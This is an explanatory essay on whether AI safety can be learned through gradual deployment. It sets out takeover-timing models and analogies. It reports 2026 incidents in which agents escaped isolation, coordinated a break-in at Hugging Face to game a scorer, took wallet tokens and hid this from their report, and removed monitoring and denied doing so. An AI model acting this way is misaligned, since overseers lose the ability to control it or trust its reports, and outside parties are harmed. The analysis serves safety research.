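Some of the confusion comes from the word *first*, though the choice of word doesn't affect how likely people are to fail. Developers have already aligned many general-purpose AIs, with varying success, and will align many more before one could defeat humanity, so one critic has suggested calling the fatal attempt the last try. AI systems might also have done much of the work on it, in which case it wouldn't be wholly humanity's try. "Last" is the better description if the attempt fails, since nobody would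 be left to make another. But if it succeeds, it would be the first of many, because the next and more capable system would also have to be safe.

### The case for many tries

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, gives the fullest version of the gradualist objection in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) and the discussion below it. He thinks the book artificially divides a continuous process into two periods. AI systems pass human level at different times in different skills, so there may be no single moment when they become superhuman. AI tools also make people better at defending themselves and at studying AI.

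Barak reworks the story of Bob to fit this picture. In his version, many generations of Bobs come between the mock town government and the real dictatorship. One would work as an intern, a later one as a manager, and others would run a real town and then a province. To deceive everyone until the end, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He finds this highly unlikely and expects failures to cause growing harm long before one could kill everyone.

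He still isn't confident of success. He accepts that people could explain the failures away, or find that their methods get worse as models improve. In that case, he writes, humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all". He also thinks it risky for one company without competitors to keep its most capable systems for internal use, since the public would then see few of the failures his argument relies on.

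A commenter on the post defines the gap as the one between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Even if the change from one to the other is gradual, the commenter argues, lessons from survivable failures must still hold in the fatal case. Barak answers that people would never have to make that leap all at once. They would face a long series of problems, each slightly harder than the last, and would only need to generalise from those they had solved to the next one. He doesn't believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after one more training run.

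Both points are sound. The last step in Barak's series is still the only one where a mistake is permanent, but people can affect how large that step is. They could try to make it smaller by increasing capability more gradually, giving models new powers one at a time, and running tests that more closely resemble the real situation. Even then, the step could stay large if a small gain in capability removes the AI's reason to behave well.

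### When a hostile AI would reveal itself

Barak's warnings will come only if some misaligned AIs act before they are likely to succeed. In a simple model from another participant in the discussion, an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it tries once it thinks the chance has reached 23%. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days. If they can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it will try on day 18. They will then probably stop it and learn from the attempt, but there is an 18% chance that the takeover succeeds.

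The outcome depends on how likely the AI must think success is before it acts, and the developers don't know that threshold. If it waited until it thought it had a 99% chance of success, the same trick would make it act when its true chance was 94%.

That threshold would depend partly on what the AI expects to happen if it waits. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. If the next model will replace it and has different goals, waiting may be worth only 0.1, so it would try at anything above a 10% chance. Most early attempts would then fail and give people warning. But if it expects later models to have the same goals, waiting may be worth 0.95, so it would wait and help them take over later. Barak doubts that a model would both care only about taking over the world and identify with its successors closely enough to leave the takeover to them.

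He also points out that many copies would be running at once, and some might give themselves away by acting too soon. If each of 500 copies had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is over 99%. But copies of the same model tend to reason alike, so they might all correctly decide to wait.

Developers could make the warnings harder to see by training models not to misbehave in ways that tests detect. Observed misbehaviour might then fall towards zero and look like progress, whether the models had better goals or were only better at hiding bad ones. Another participant describes a case in which AIs above a certain level can hide reliably but can't take over until they are much more capable. Researchers could then study deceptive AIs only below the level at which hiding works, but their methods would have to keep working up to the level at which takeover becomes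 possible. Barak agrees that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but expects useful lessons from current and upcoming models.

### How much safe trials can reduce the risk

A simple calculation shows how both sides could be right about learning from trials. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a developer's methods would have a 50% chance of failing at the critical try, and each safe trial reveals enough faults to halve that chance. After *n* trials, the risk is:

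50% / 2ⁿ

Now suppose instead that 5 of those 50 percentage points come from conditions that no safe trial reproduces, such as an AI having a real chance to take over. Trials can reduce only the other 45 points, so the risk is:

5% + 45% / 2ⁿ

| Safe trials | Risk if trials can reveal every fault | Risk if 5 points are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 5.7% |
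| 9 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

For the first few trials, the two developers would see similar progress. After nine trials, one would face a risk of about 0.1% and the other about 5%, though their records of safe trials might look identical. More trials of the same kind would barely help the second developer, who would need trials closer to the real situation, a way to check the AI's goals directly, or limits that keep any AI from having the opportunity.

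Barak in effect argues that the part of the risk that is out of reach is small and that people can shrink it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it is most of the risk. Nobody has measured it, and the calculation can't settle who is right. But the calculation shows that the number of trials is a poor measure of safety, and that gradual progress is valuable mainly when it makes the last trials realistic.

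One participant in the discussion of Barak's post describes the situation as a repeated game that people can lose only once. People might align one superintelligence and then face a more capable one a year later. If each of ten such systems carried an independent 5% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40%, compared with about 1% if each risk were 0.1%. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because an AI that could have taken over and chose not to would give developers their first evidence from After, though that evidence would be weaker if the AI might be waiting for better odds.

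### Moon landings, space probes and reactors

Engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which worked because people had practised in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and returned. Only the final descent, the landing and the take-off remained untried. The Moon's gravity was the same in the rehearsal as in the landing, but a misaligned AI might behave differently in a test than in real use because it had worked out that it was being tested.

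Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the analogy of a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. They accept that probes sometimes work the first time, but attribute this to reliable tools and theories that make strong predictions, which they think AI research lacks. The analogy illustrates well the difficulty of testing a system in one environment and operating it in another. But a space agency that loses a probe can investigate and build a better one, while AI developers might not get another attempt.

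Nuclear reactors are a closer match for the dispute about gradual change. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. Engineers use *k* for the average number of further splits that each split causes. At *k* = 1 the reaction is steady, and above 1 it grows. Most of the neutrons come out almost instantly, but in uranium-235 fuel about 0.65% come out up to several minutes later. While *k* is slightly above 1, the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so it grows slowly. Once *k* exceeds 1 by more than about 0.65%, the instant neutrons can sustain the growth alone, and the reaction becomes too fast to control.

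Even a tiny surplus would be dangerous without the delay. Suppose k is 1.001 and each generation of neutrons takes a ten-thousandth of a second. If every neutron came out instantly, power would increase about 22,000-fold in one second. With the delayed neutrons, power takes most of a minute to double, so operators have time to insert control rods that absorb neutrons.

A very small, smooth change in one quantity can take a reactor from controllable to uncontrollable. That supports Harms's claim that a point of no return doesn't require a jump. The example also supports Barak, because engineers have run reactors safely for decades by staying short of that point. Barak complains that the book dwells on accidents in reactors and spacecraft and never mentions the ones that worked. Their success rate counts against the idea that people must fail at problems of this kind, but a rate that is acceptable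 for space probes would be far too low where one failure is final.

Reactor engineers know which quantity matters, can measure it while the reactor runs at low power, and know the value at which it becomes dangerous. AI developers have no single measure like *k* for the danger of a takeover, and they don't know how wide their margin is. The nearest equivalent to the reactor's 0.65% margin would be a range of capability in which misaligned AIs try to take over and fail. If that range is wide, companies could pass through it slowly and learn from several failed attempts. If the AIs wait until they are capable enough to succeed, or a company crosses the range in one large training run, there may be no failed attempt to learn from.

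## What developers have learned from failures so far

Gradual progress makes AI safer only if developers learn from the failures they survive. AI companies have based much of their safety policy on the expectation that they will learn from them. In 2026, their models failed often and seriously enough to test that expectation.

### Why companies expect to learn from each release

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI writes that it used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. People who expect such a moment can only practise for it, by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they seem. OpenAI cites its handling of GPT-2, an early language model that it initially declined to release in 2019, as an example. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this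 view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing a model helps safety.

Developers also need iterative deployment because laboratory tests can't cover everything that people will do with a model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for finding failures that nobody thought to test for. A reasoning model searches users' responses for signs that another model has done something wrong, then tries to work out what happened.

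OpenAI wrote in its policy that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expected that some future models might be too risky for general release, in which case it might offer them only to trusted users or run them in restricted settings.

Google DeepMind makes a similar assumption, which it calls "approximate continuity", in its April 2025 safety paper by Shah and colleagues. According to *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of the paper, DeepMind assumes that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. If so, it can test its safety methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken assumptions as it goes. Its methods also only need to work on the improvements it can foresee, rather than on an arbitrarily capable AI.

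DeepMind accepts in its paper that AI systems doing research could speed up progress so much that people would have very little time to notice problems and react. Its answer is to have AI systems do more and more of the safety research, which only works if people can trust those systems.

### Objections to the policy

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an essay in MIRI's single-author series, questions what OpenAI means by "continuous". Forecasters usually call progress continuous if it follows the trend in past data. But OpenAI also expects AGI to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. People might predict such a change correctly and still be unable to manage it.

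The essay also argues that if nobody knows whether superintelligence would kill everyone, developers should wait until they can show that it would not. OpenAI instead treats uncertainty as a reason to keep building and learn from the results. The essay compares this with a 1954 advertisement in which tobacco companies stressed doubts about the link between smoking and cancer. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI does list serious dangers, including an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". But the argument that developers should have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it is strong, because OpenAI's plan depends on future AI helping to align superintelligence, and the company admits that nobody has shown this will work.

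Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accepts iterative deployment but disputes OpenAI's account of its past. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage was closely involved in the release of GPT-2. He considers that release an early case of iterative deployment because OpenAI put the model out in stages, sharing what it learned each time. He says the company's caution had nothing to do with expecting a sudden AGI. He worries that OpenAI now regards concerns as alarmist unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

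Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be that similar. A company that keeps several generations of models for internal use between releases would not meet his condition.

### Whether anyone can test the pessimists' claims

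In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend trial and repair. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares make predictions about future superintelligence but no testable predictions about earlier systems. They add that millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations the models never encountered in training, and hardly ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would justify suspecting a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies of being a poisoner.

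The pessimists cite misbehaviour by real models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and flattery of users. Barnett and colleagues consider this behaviour recognisably human, so they don't think it supports the claim that AI has alien motives. Like Barak, they reject a sharp line between Before and After. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can observe and correct problems. They point out that between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI made its models far more controllable by repeatedly releasing them and fixing what went wrong.

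Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for predictions about systems that exist. But a theory can be hard to test and still be true, and the cookie comparison assumes that we understand the motives of AI models as well as those of co-workers. We have long experience with other people, and co-workers, unlike AI models, were not trained on ratings of how nice they seemed. Barnett and colleagues also make the testable prediction that, if AI systems are now entering the middle stage, developers should be noticing failures, fixing them and seeing fewer of the same kind.

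### The economics of learning about harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. In their model, society learns about the danger over time. If it can't fully undo the damage, it does best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as evidence of safety accumulates. It may even be best to adopt a more productive technology more slowly, if the possible damage grows with productivity.

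Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied that this conclusion depends on how people learn. If they discover harms only by using the technology, they learn little by waiting and find the harms sooner by adopting it faster. His case is stronger when people can later stop using the technology.

A made-up example shows what they disagree about. Suppose an AI system would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw. With the flaw, it would bring no benefits and would cause damage of 2,000 if everyone used it.

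| What the developer does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Releases it to everyone at once | −110 |
| Never releases it | 0 |
| Studies it for a year, if study is sure to reveal the flaw | 81 |
| Tries it on 5% of users for a year, if the damage is also 5% | 71 |
| Tries it on 5% of users, if even a small trial can cause all the damage | −119 |

Studying an AI before release is the best choice when it can reveal the flaw. If the flaw appears only in use, a small trial is far better than releasing the AI to everyone immediately or not releasing it, which supports Gans. But a trial limits the damage only if the damage depends on how many people use the AI. An AI that escapes from a trial may do as much harm as one that everyone uses. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution is then justified, even though the developer learns nothing by waiting. The developer would need a safer way to learn, such as a test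 environment the AI can't escape, but several of the failures of 2026 happened in environments that developers had believed to be secure.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's best example of iterative deployment is an internal model it built to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that it also misbehaved in ways that tests before its internal release had not revealed.

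In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results to a public website. It spent an hour getting around the restrictions that blocked outside access. Earlier, less persistent models had given up.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model got worse at remembering its instructions in long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging each action separately, and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then reran some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in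 severity. In the first few weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

This is how iterative deployment should work. A small group used the model under supervision, saw what the tests had missed, and could stop the model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public submission but couldn't undo everything, because other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries credited it. The leak was harmless, but it would have done harm if the model had published something dangerous.

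OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it discovered that its agents had probably attacked another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. For about a week, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged activity on the company's own systems, and by the next day staff had connected that activity to the break-in.

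OpenAI's technical report on the attack shows that the company had several earlier chances to act:

- **8 May.** During training, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task, because the files it needed were online and it had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a way to reach them.
- **12 and 13 May.** Another agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a missing file. More agents found such notes and began to leave their own.
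- **About 26 May.** A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test, and decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- **5 July.** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
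- **8 July.** Agents found a new way to exchange messages and reached the internet again.

Detection was only part of the problem. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in May, June and early July, but the managers responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

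The early July repairs held for about a day. OpenAI had closed the route the agents were using, but it had trained some of them while the earlier messages were circulating, and those agents looked for another way to communicate. The company later found that training had rewarded related behaviour, in which an agent with a missing or broken tool sometimes completed its task by exploiting the systems around it. This became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack.

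METR (2026) and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's request. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept their answers as honestly found. Many news reports assumed the agents were trying to steal the test answers, but the investigators told Forlini (2026) that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without doing the work.

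That makes the attack a case of reward hacking, and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking among the most plausible risks because existing systems already did it, but nobody had predicted that hundreds of agents would organise a break-in at another company to improve their test scores.

The investigation found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were ones no model had ever solved, although these made up only 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion if they had longer to work. Impossible tasks and plenty of time were therefore a risky combination, and developers can check for both before a test begins. OpenAI also found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could make attacks on outside systems more than a hundred times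 rarer. This is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but less reassuring about research inside the company, which lacked those safeguards.

OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. Staff should now pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm about it is false. On 27 June, by contrast, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible but generous, because OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

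The immediate harm was limited, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

### Failures that took months to find

After July, developers searched their records and found many more incidents. OpenAI alone has acknowledged dozens. In June, for example, its agents got into an Australian Medicare portal, which the company discovered in August. Also in June, a model updating a cryptocurrency app took tokens from a stranger's digital wallet to pay for a step in its task. According to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, the model first considered whether this was ethical and decided to go ahead because the tokens were from a test network and had no real value. The model left the episode out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only in late September,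 when the company applied its new monitoring to old records.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four similar incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, all in security tests that its staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that real systems installed. An internal model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off, and an early version of Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after trying and failing to abort the task.

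Anadolu Agency reported in July that the first three incidents dated back to April. The Opus 4.6 case, which Anthropic disclosed last, may well be the oldest, because the company had released that model in February. In August Anthropic said it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay |
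|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Before July | During supervised use | Not given |
| Breaches in Anthropic's tests (first three) | From April | By 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Messages between OpenAI's agents | From 12 May | About 26 May | 2 weeks |
| Access to the Medicare portal | June | August | About 2 months |
| Tokens taken from a wallet | 26 June | 25 September | 91 days |
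| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet again | 20 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorised scope | In internal tests | Before release | Not given |

The table uses the disclosure date for Anthropic's tests and the September escape, so the companies may have known about them earlier. The delays seem to get shorter partly because recent incidents that take a long time to find aren't listed yet. An incident from September that takes six months to find won't appear in any list until March 2027. Incidents that nobody ever finds are also missing.

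Long delays in discovering failures weaken iterative deployment, even when nothing terrible happens in the meantime. The model that took the tokens was from the GPT-5.6 series, and OpenAI discovered what it had done only after starting to release GPT-6 Astra, too late to apply the lesson to that next generation before release.

Outsiders also found some failures before the companies disclosed them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers discovered roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. People had edited the site about 20 times in the previous decade. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the incident for weeks. The company then promised a framework for reporting such incidents and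 said it was "past time" for one, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

Other companies, regulators and researchers can't learn from failures that a developer keeps secret. They may also find future failures harder to study. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that OpenAI was making changes that would hinder investigations like the one into the Hugging Face attack. For that investigation, METR and Redwood relied on about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning. If models stop writing down their reasoning, or developers stop sharing it, investigators may know what an agent did but have to guess why.

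### Trouble after the repairs

OpenAI announced its new security measures on 18 August. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since making the changes. The company blamed a gap in its network restrictions and paused training again while it fixed the gap and looked for others.

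The escape did far less damage than the July attack, and OpenAI disclosed it within days. But the repairs had failed to keep agents off the internet, which was their most basic purpose. There may have been other escapes. Transluce, an independent research group, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

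In some later incidents, models interfered with the safeguards meant to catch misbehaviour. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli* describes two cases from ordinary programming work at OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra removed monitoring from a user's code and denied it when the user asked. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, blocked automatic safety alerts because it had misapplied an old instruction about sending messages. OpenAI is developing tests to find out whether its models tend to disable monitoring or these were isolated mistakes. The answer matters because monitoring was one of the main lessons of July.

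In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI thought the behaviour might have come from training the model to resist prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI reads), but Hindustan Times notes that the company was unsure. If the explanation is right, fixing one fault helped cause another, and developers would need to test fixes as widely as they test new models.

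The outcome was better with GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests caught a problem before the model reached customers. In September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests. But withholding a model from customers doesn't make it safe to run inside the company, and most of the year's worst incidents involved models in training or testing.

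### How far the lessons carried over

AI systems have acted against their developers' wishes, sometimes in large numbers, but the developers could still shut them down, study them and change their training. Monitoring that OpenAI built in response to one failure uncovered others. Barnett and colleagues expected this middle stage, which has taught developers about the causes of misbehaviour.

Their prediction that people would correct the problems has been less accurate so far. OpenAI's most successful repairs dealt with particular routes and situations, but the agents still tended to look for another way around an obstacle. Persistence is hard to train away because it also makes agents useful. OpenAI wants a model that tries a hundred approaches to a mathematical problem but stops at the first sign of a security barrier. During training, however, it sometimes rewarded models for getting past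 such barriers.

The year's failures don't prove the pessimists right either. None of these agents is known to have sought lasting power, and the largest group was mostly trying to score better on a test. Developers learned what happens when AI systems cheat while people can still stop them, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear a final situation in which people no longer can. Still, OpenAI took at least a week to connect its own agents to a break-in that another company had already announced. More capable agents with more ambitious goals could have used that week to make themselves harder to stop.

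Counts of incidents can't yet show whether the repairs are working. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against what their users intended, including 25 in which the agent both exceeded its task and used deception. But it only collects known examples, so it can't give a rate. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The rate per use would have risen by 8% if people used agents as much as they did in March, but fallen by almost half if they used them twice as much. To tell which is closer to the truth, researchers would need companies to publish how much work their agents do, including inside the companies, and how often they go wrong.

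## How long the window for action is, and what would lengthen it

In 2026 developers sometimes took months to find a failure and weeks more to repair it. How much such delays matter depends on the *window for action*, the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the point after which nobody can avert it. People have to notice the sign, decide what to do and finish the repair before the window closes:

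time to detect + time to decide + time to repair < window

People can improve their chances of acting in time by responding faster, learning to recognise an earlier sign of danger, or slowing the growth of capability so the danger arrives later.

### A six-month response at different speeds

Suppose a response always takes six months: three to notice the sign, one to decide and two to repair. Three months is about how long OpenAI took to discover that its model had taken tokens from a stranger's wallet. By the time the repair is ready, the time horizon of the best models will be 1.8 times as long if it doubles every seven months, or 2.8 times as long if it doubles every four.

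Whether the repair comes in time depends on how much models still have to improve after the first sign before they become dangerous. The last column of this table shows what would happen if the recent pace of improvement doubled again.

| Growth in time horizon between sign and danger | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 month to spare | 2 months late | 4 months late |
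| 4 times | 8 months to spare | 2 months to spare | 2 months late |
| 8 times | 15 months to spare | 6 months to spare | Just in time |

A company that responded in time at the old pace could therefore be too late at the new pace, even if it responded just as quickly. If it noticed the sign within a week instead of three months, its whole response would take a little over three months, which would be in time even in the first row at the four-month pace.

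These figures assume a constant pace. If AI systems speed up AI research during the six months, the window will be shorter than it looked when the first sign appeared.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. At the short end of that range, a six-month response that began that September would have finished just in time. Eleven weeks later, he was still proposing an outline for legislation.

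### From one developer to everyone

While only one developer's model has a dangerous ability, other people have time to prepare before the ability spreads. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an *adaptation buffer* in 2025. She argued that nobody can keep an ability scarce forever, because it gets cheaper to reproduce, but that everyone else can learn from the first model what to prepare for.

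Anthropic tried to use such a buffer in April 2026, after finding that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the plan, which included up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

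The model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The makers fixed both. For many flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that would let the company prove later what it had known without showing attackers where to look.

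Defenders had a lot of software to repair and little time before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would probably catch up with the best models. Open-weight models have trailed by about four months overall and by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while capabilities would probably advance a lot within months. If maintainers could repair a tenth of the serious flaws each month, they would have repaired 40% after four months and 70% after seven. They would have to choose well which flaws to repair first, and users would then have to install the repairs.

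Anthropic also could not control how long the buffer lasted. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one particular simulated attack on a company network, and a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, completed it too. In October, Anthropic opened its strongest cybersecurity models to any security professional who qualified, with three levels of access.

The lag is so short partly because developers who are behind can learn from those ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines this for Chinese companies, whose models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which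 means training a model on the answers of a better one. They also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old and benefit from published research.

American companies have tried to lengthen the lag by hiding their models' full reasoning and watching for customers who collect answers in bulk. Anthropic reports early evidence that this cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk says that hiding the reasoning protects programming skills less well, because a customer can still see which files a model edits and which tests it runs. Programming is also the most useful skill for building cyberattacks and better AI.

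Companies could also wait longer before releasing each new model. An extra six months would give defenders more time before an ability spread, because rivals would have nothing newer to copy in the meantime. The delay would not prevent a model from causing harm inside the company, as several did in 2026.

### While AI can help but not overpower people

A second window opens when AI systems become good enough to speed up safety research, and closes when they could overpower people if they tried. In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith calls this period a "sweet spot" and compares two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI. In the other, they help people align AI, measure its risks and hold back its development when the risks are too great. He wants the second loop to keep up with the first or restrain it.

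Amodei thinks this window is open now. He says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous AI. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had even one or two extra years to work on alignment before AI reached critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for better testing, more reliable operations and research into how models work inside.

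Anthropic described its work on automated alignment researchers in August 2026, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI also expect AI to do much of their future safety research. A model with bad motives could sabotage that research at any of these companies. For example, it might leave a gap in a test for deception that it was asked to design. This is less of a concern for narrow tasks with answers that people can check, such as finding a flaw they have planted in another model.

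Even a well-meaning AI may produce poor research, as models did on METR's test-design task, or research that is hard to check. If people have to do the checking, and it takes a quarter of the research time, AI can make safety research at most four times as fast. Capability research can often be checked automatically, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster or a model gets more answers right. The same AI might therefore speed up capability research much more than safety research.

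The window might also be very short. An AI that can solve the hardest alignment problems may need to understand people and computers well enough to be dangerous already. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calls the companies' plans for AI-assisted safety research nebulous and thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower progress.

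Anthropic has adopted a rule that could help safety research keep up with capabilities research. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for alignment and security work during that time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work. Safety work can be hard to separate from capabilities work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

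### Decisions that have to come first

A third window is political. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would have to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that help rulers hold on to power, claims to resources in space, and whether some digital beings deserve moral consideration.

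If a century of progress took five years, ordinary lawmaking would fall far behind. A law that took 18 months to pass would arrive after the equivalent of 30 years of change, like a telephone law started in 1995 and passed in 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

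MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions cannot wait for a superintelligence's advice, contrary to the common view that only alignment matters because an aligned superintelligence could solve the other problems. One such decision is who should control the superintelligence, since somebody will already control it by the time it exists. Rules about sharing power are also easier to agree on while nobody knows who will have the most.

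Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors also warn, in a passage quoted by Stan, that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". According to GovAI, they want governments to prepare responses in advance, including emergency plans for losing control of an AI system, the means to shut down high-stakes experiments, and tools for verifying international agreements. A government with such a plan could decide in days instead of months.

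A drawback of acting early is that legislators have to write rules for systems nobody has seen. Amodei's remark about 2023 shows how an early measure can miss its target. Preparing tools and plans carries less of this risk than writing detailed rules, because a government can leave the tools and plans unused if the danger never comes.

### Speed limits on AI research

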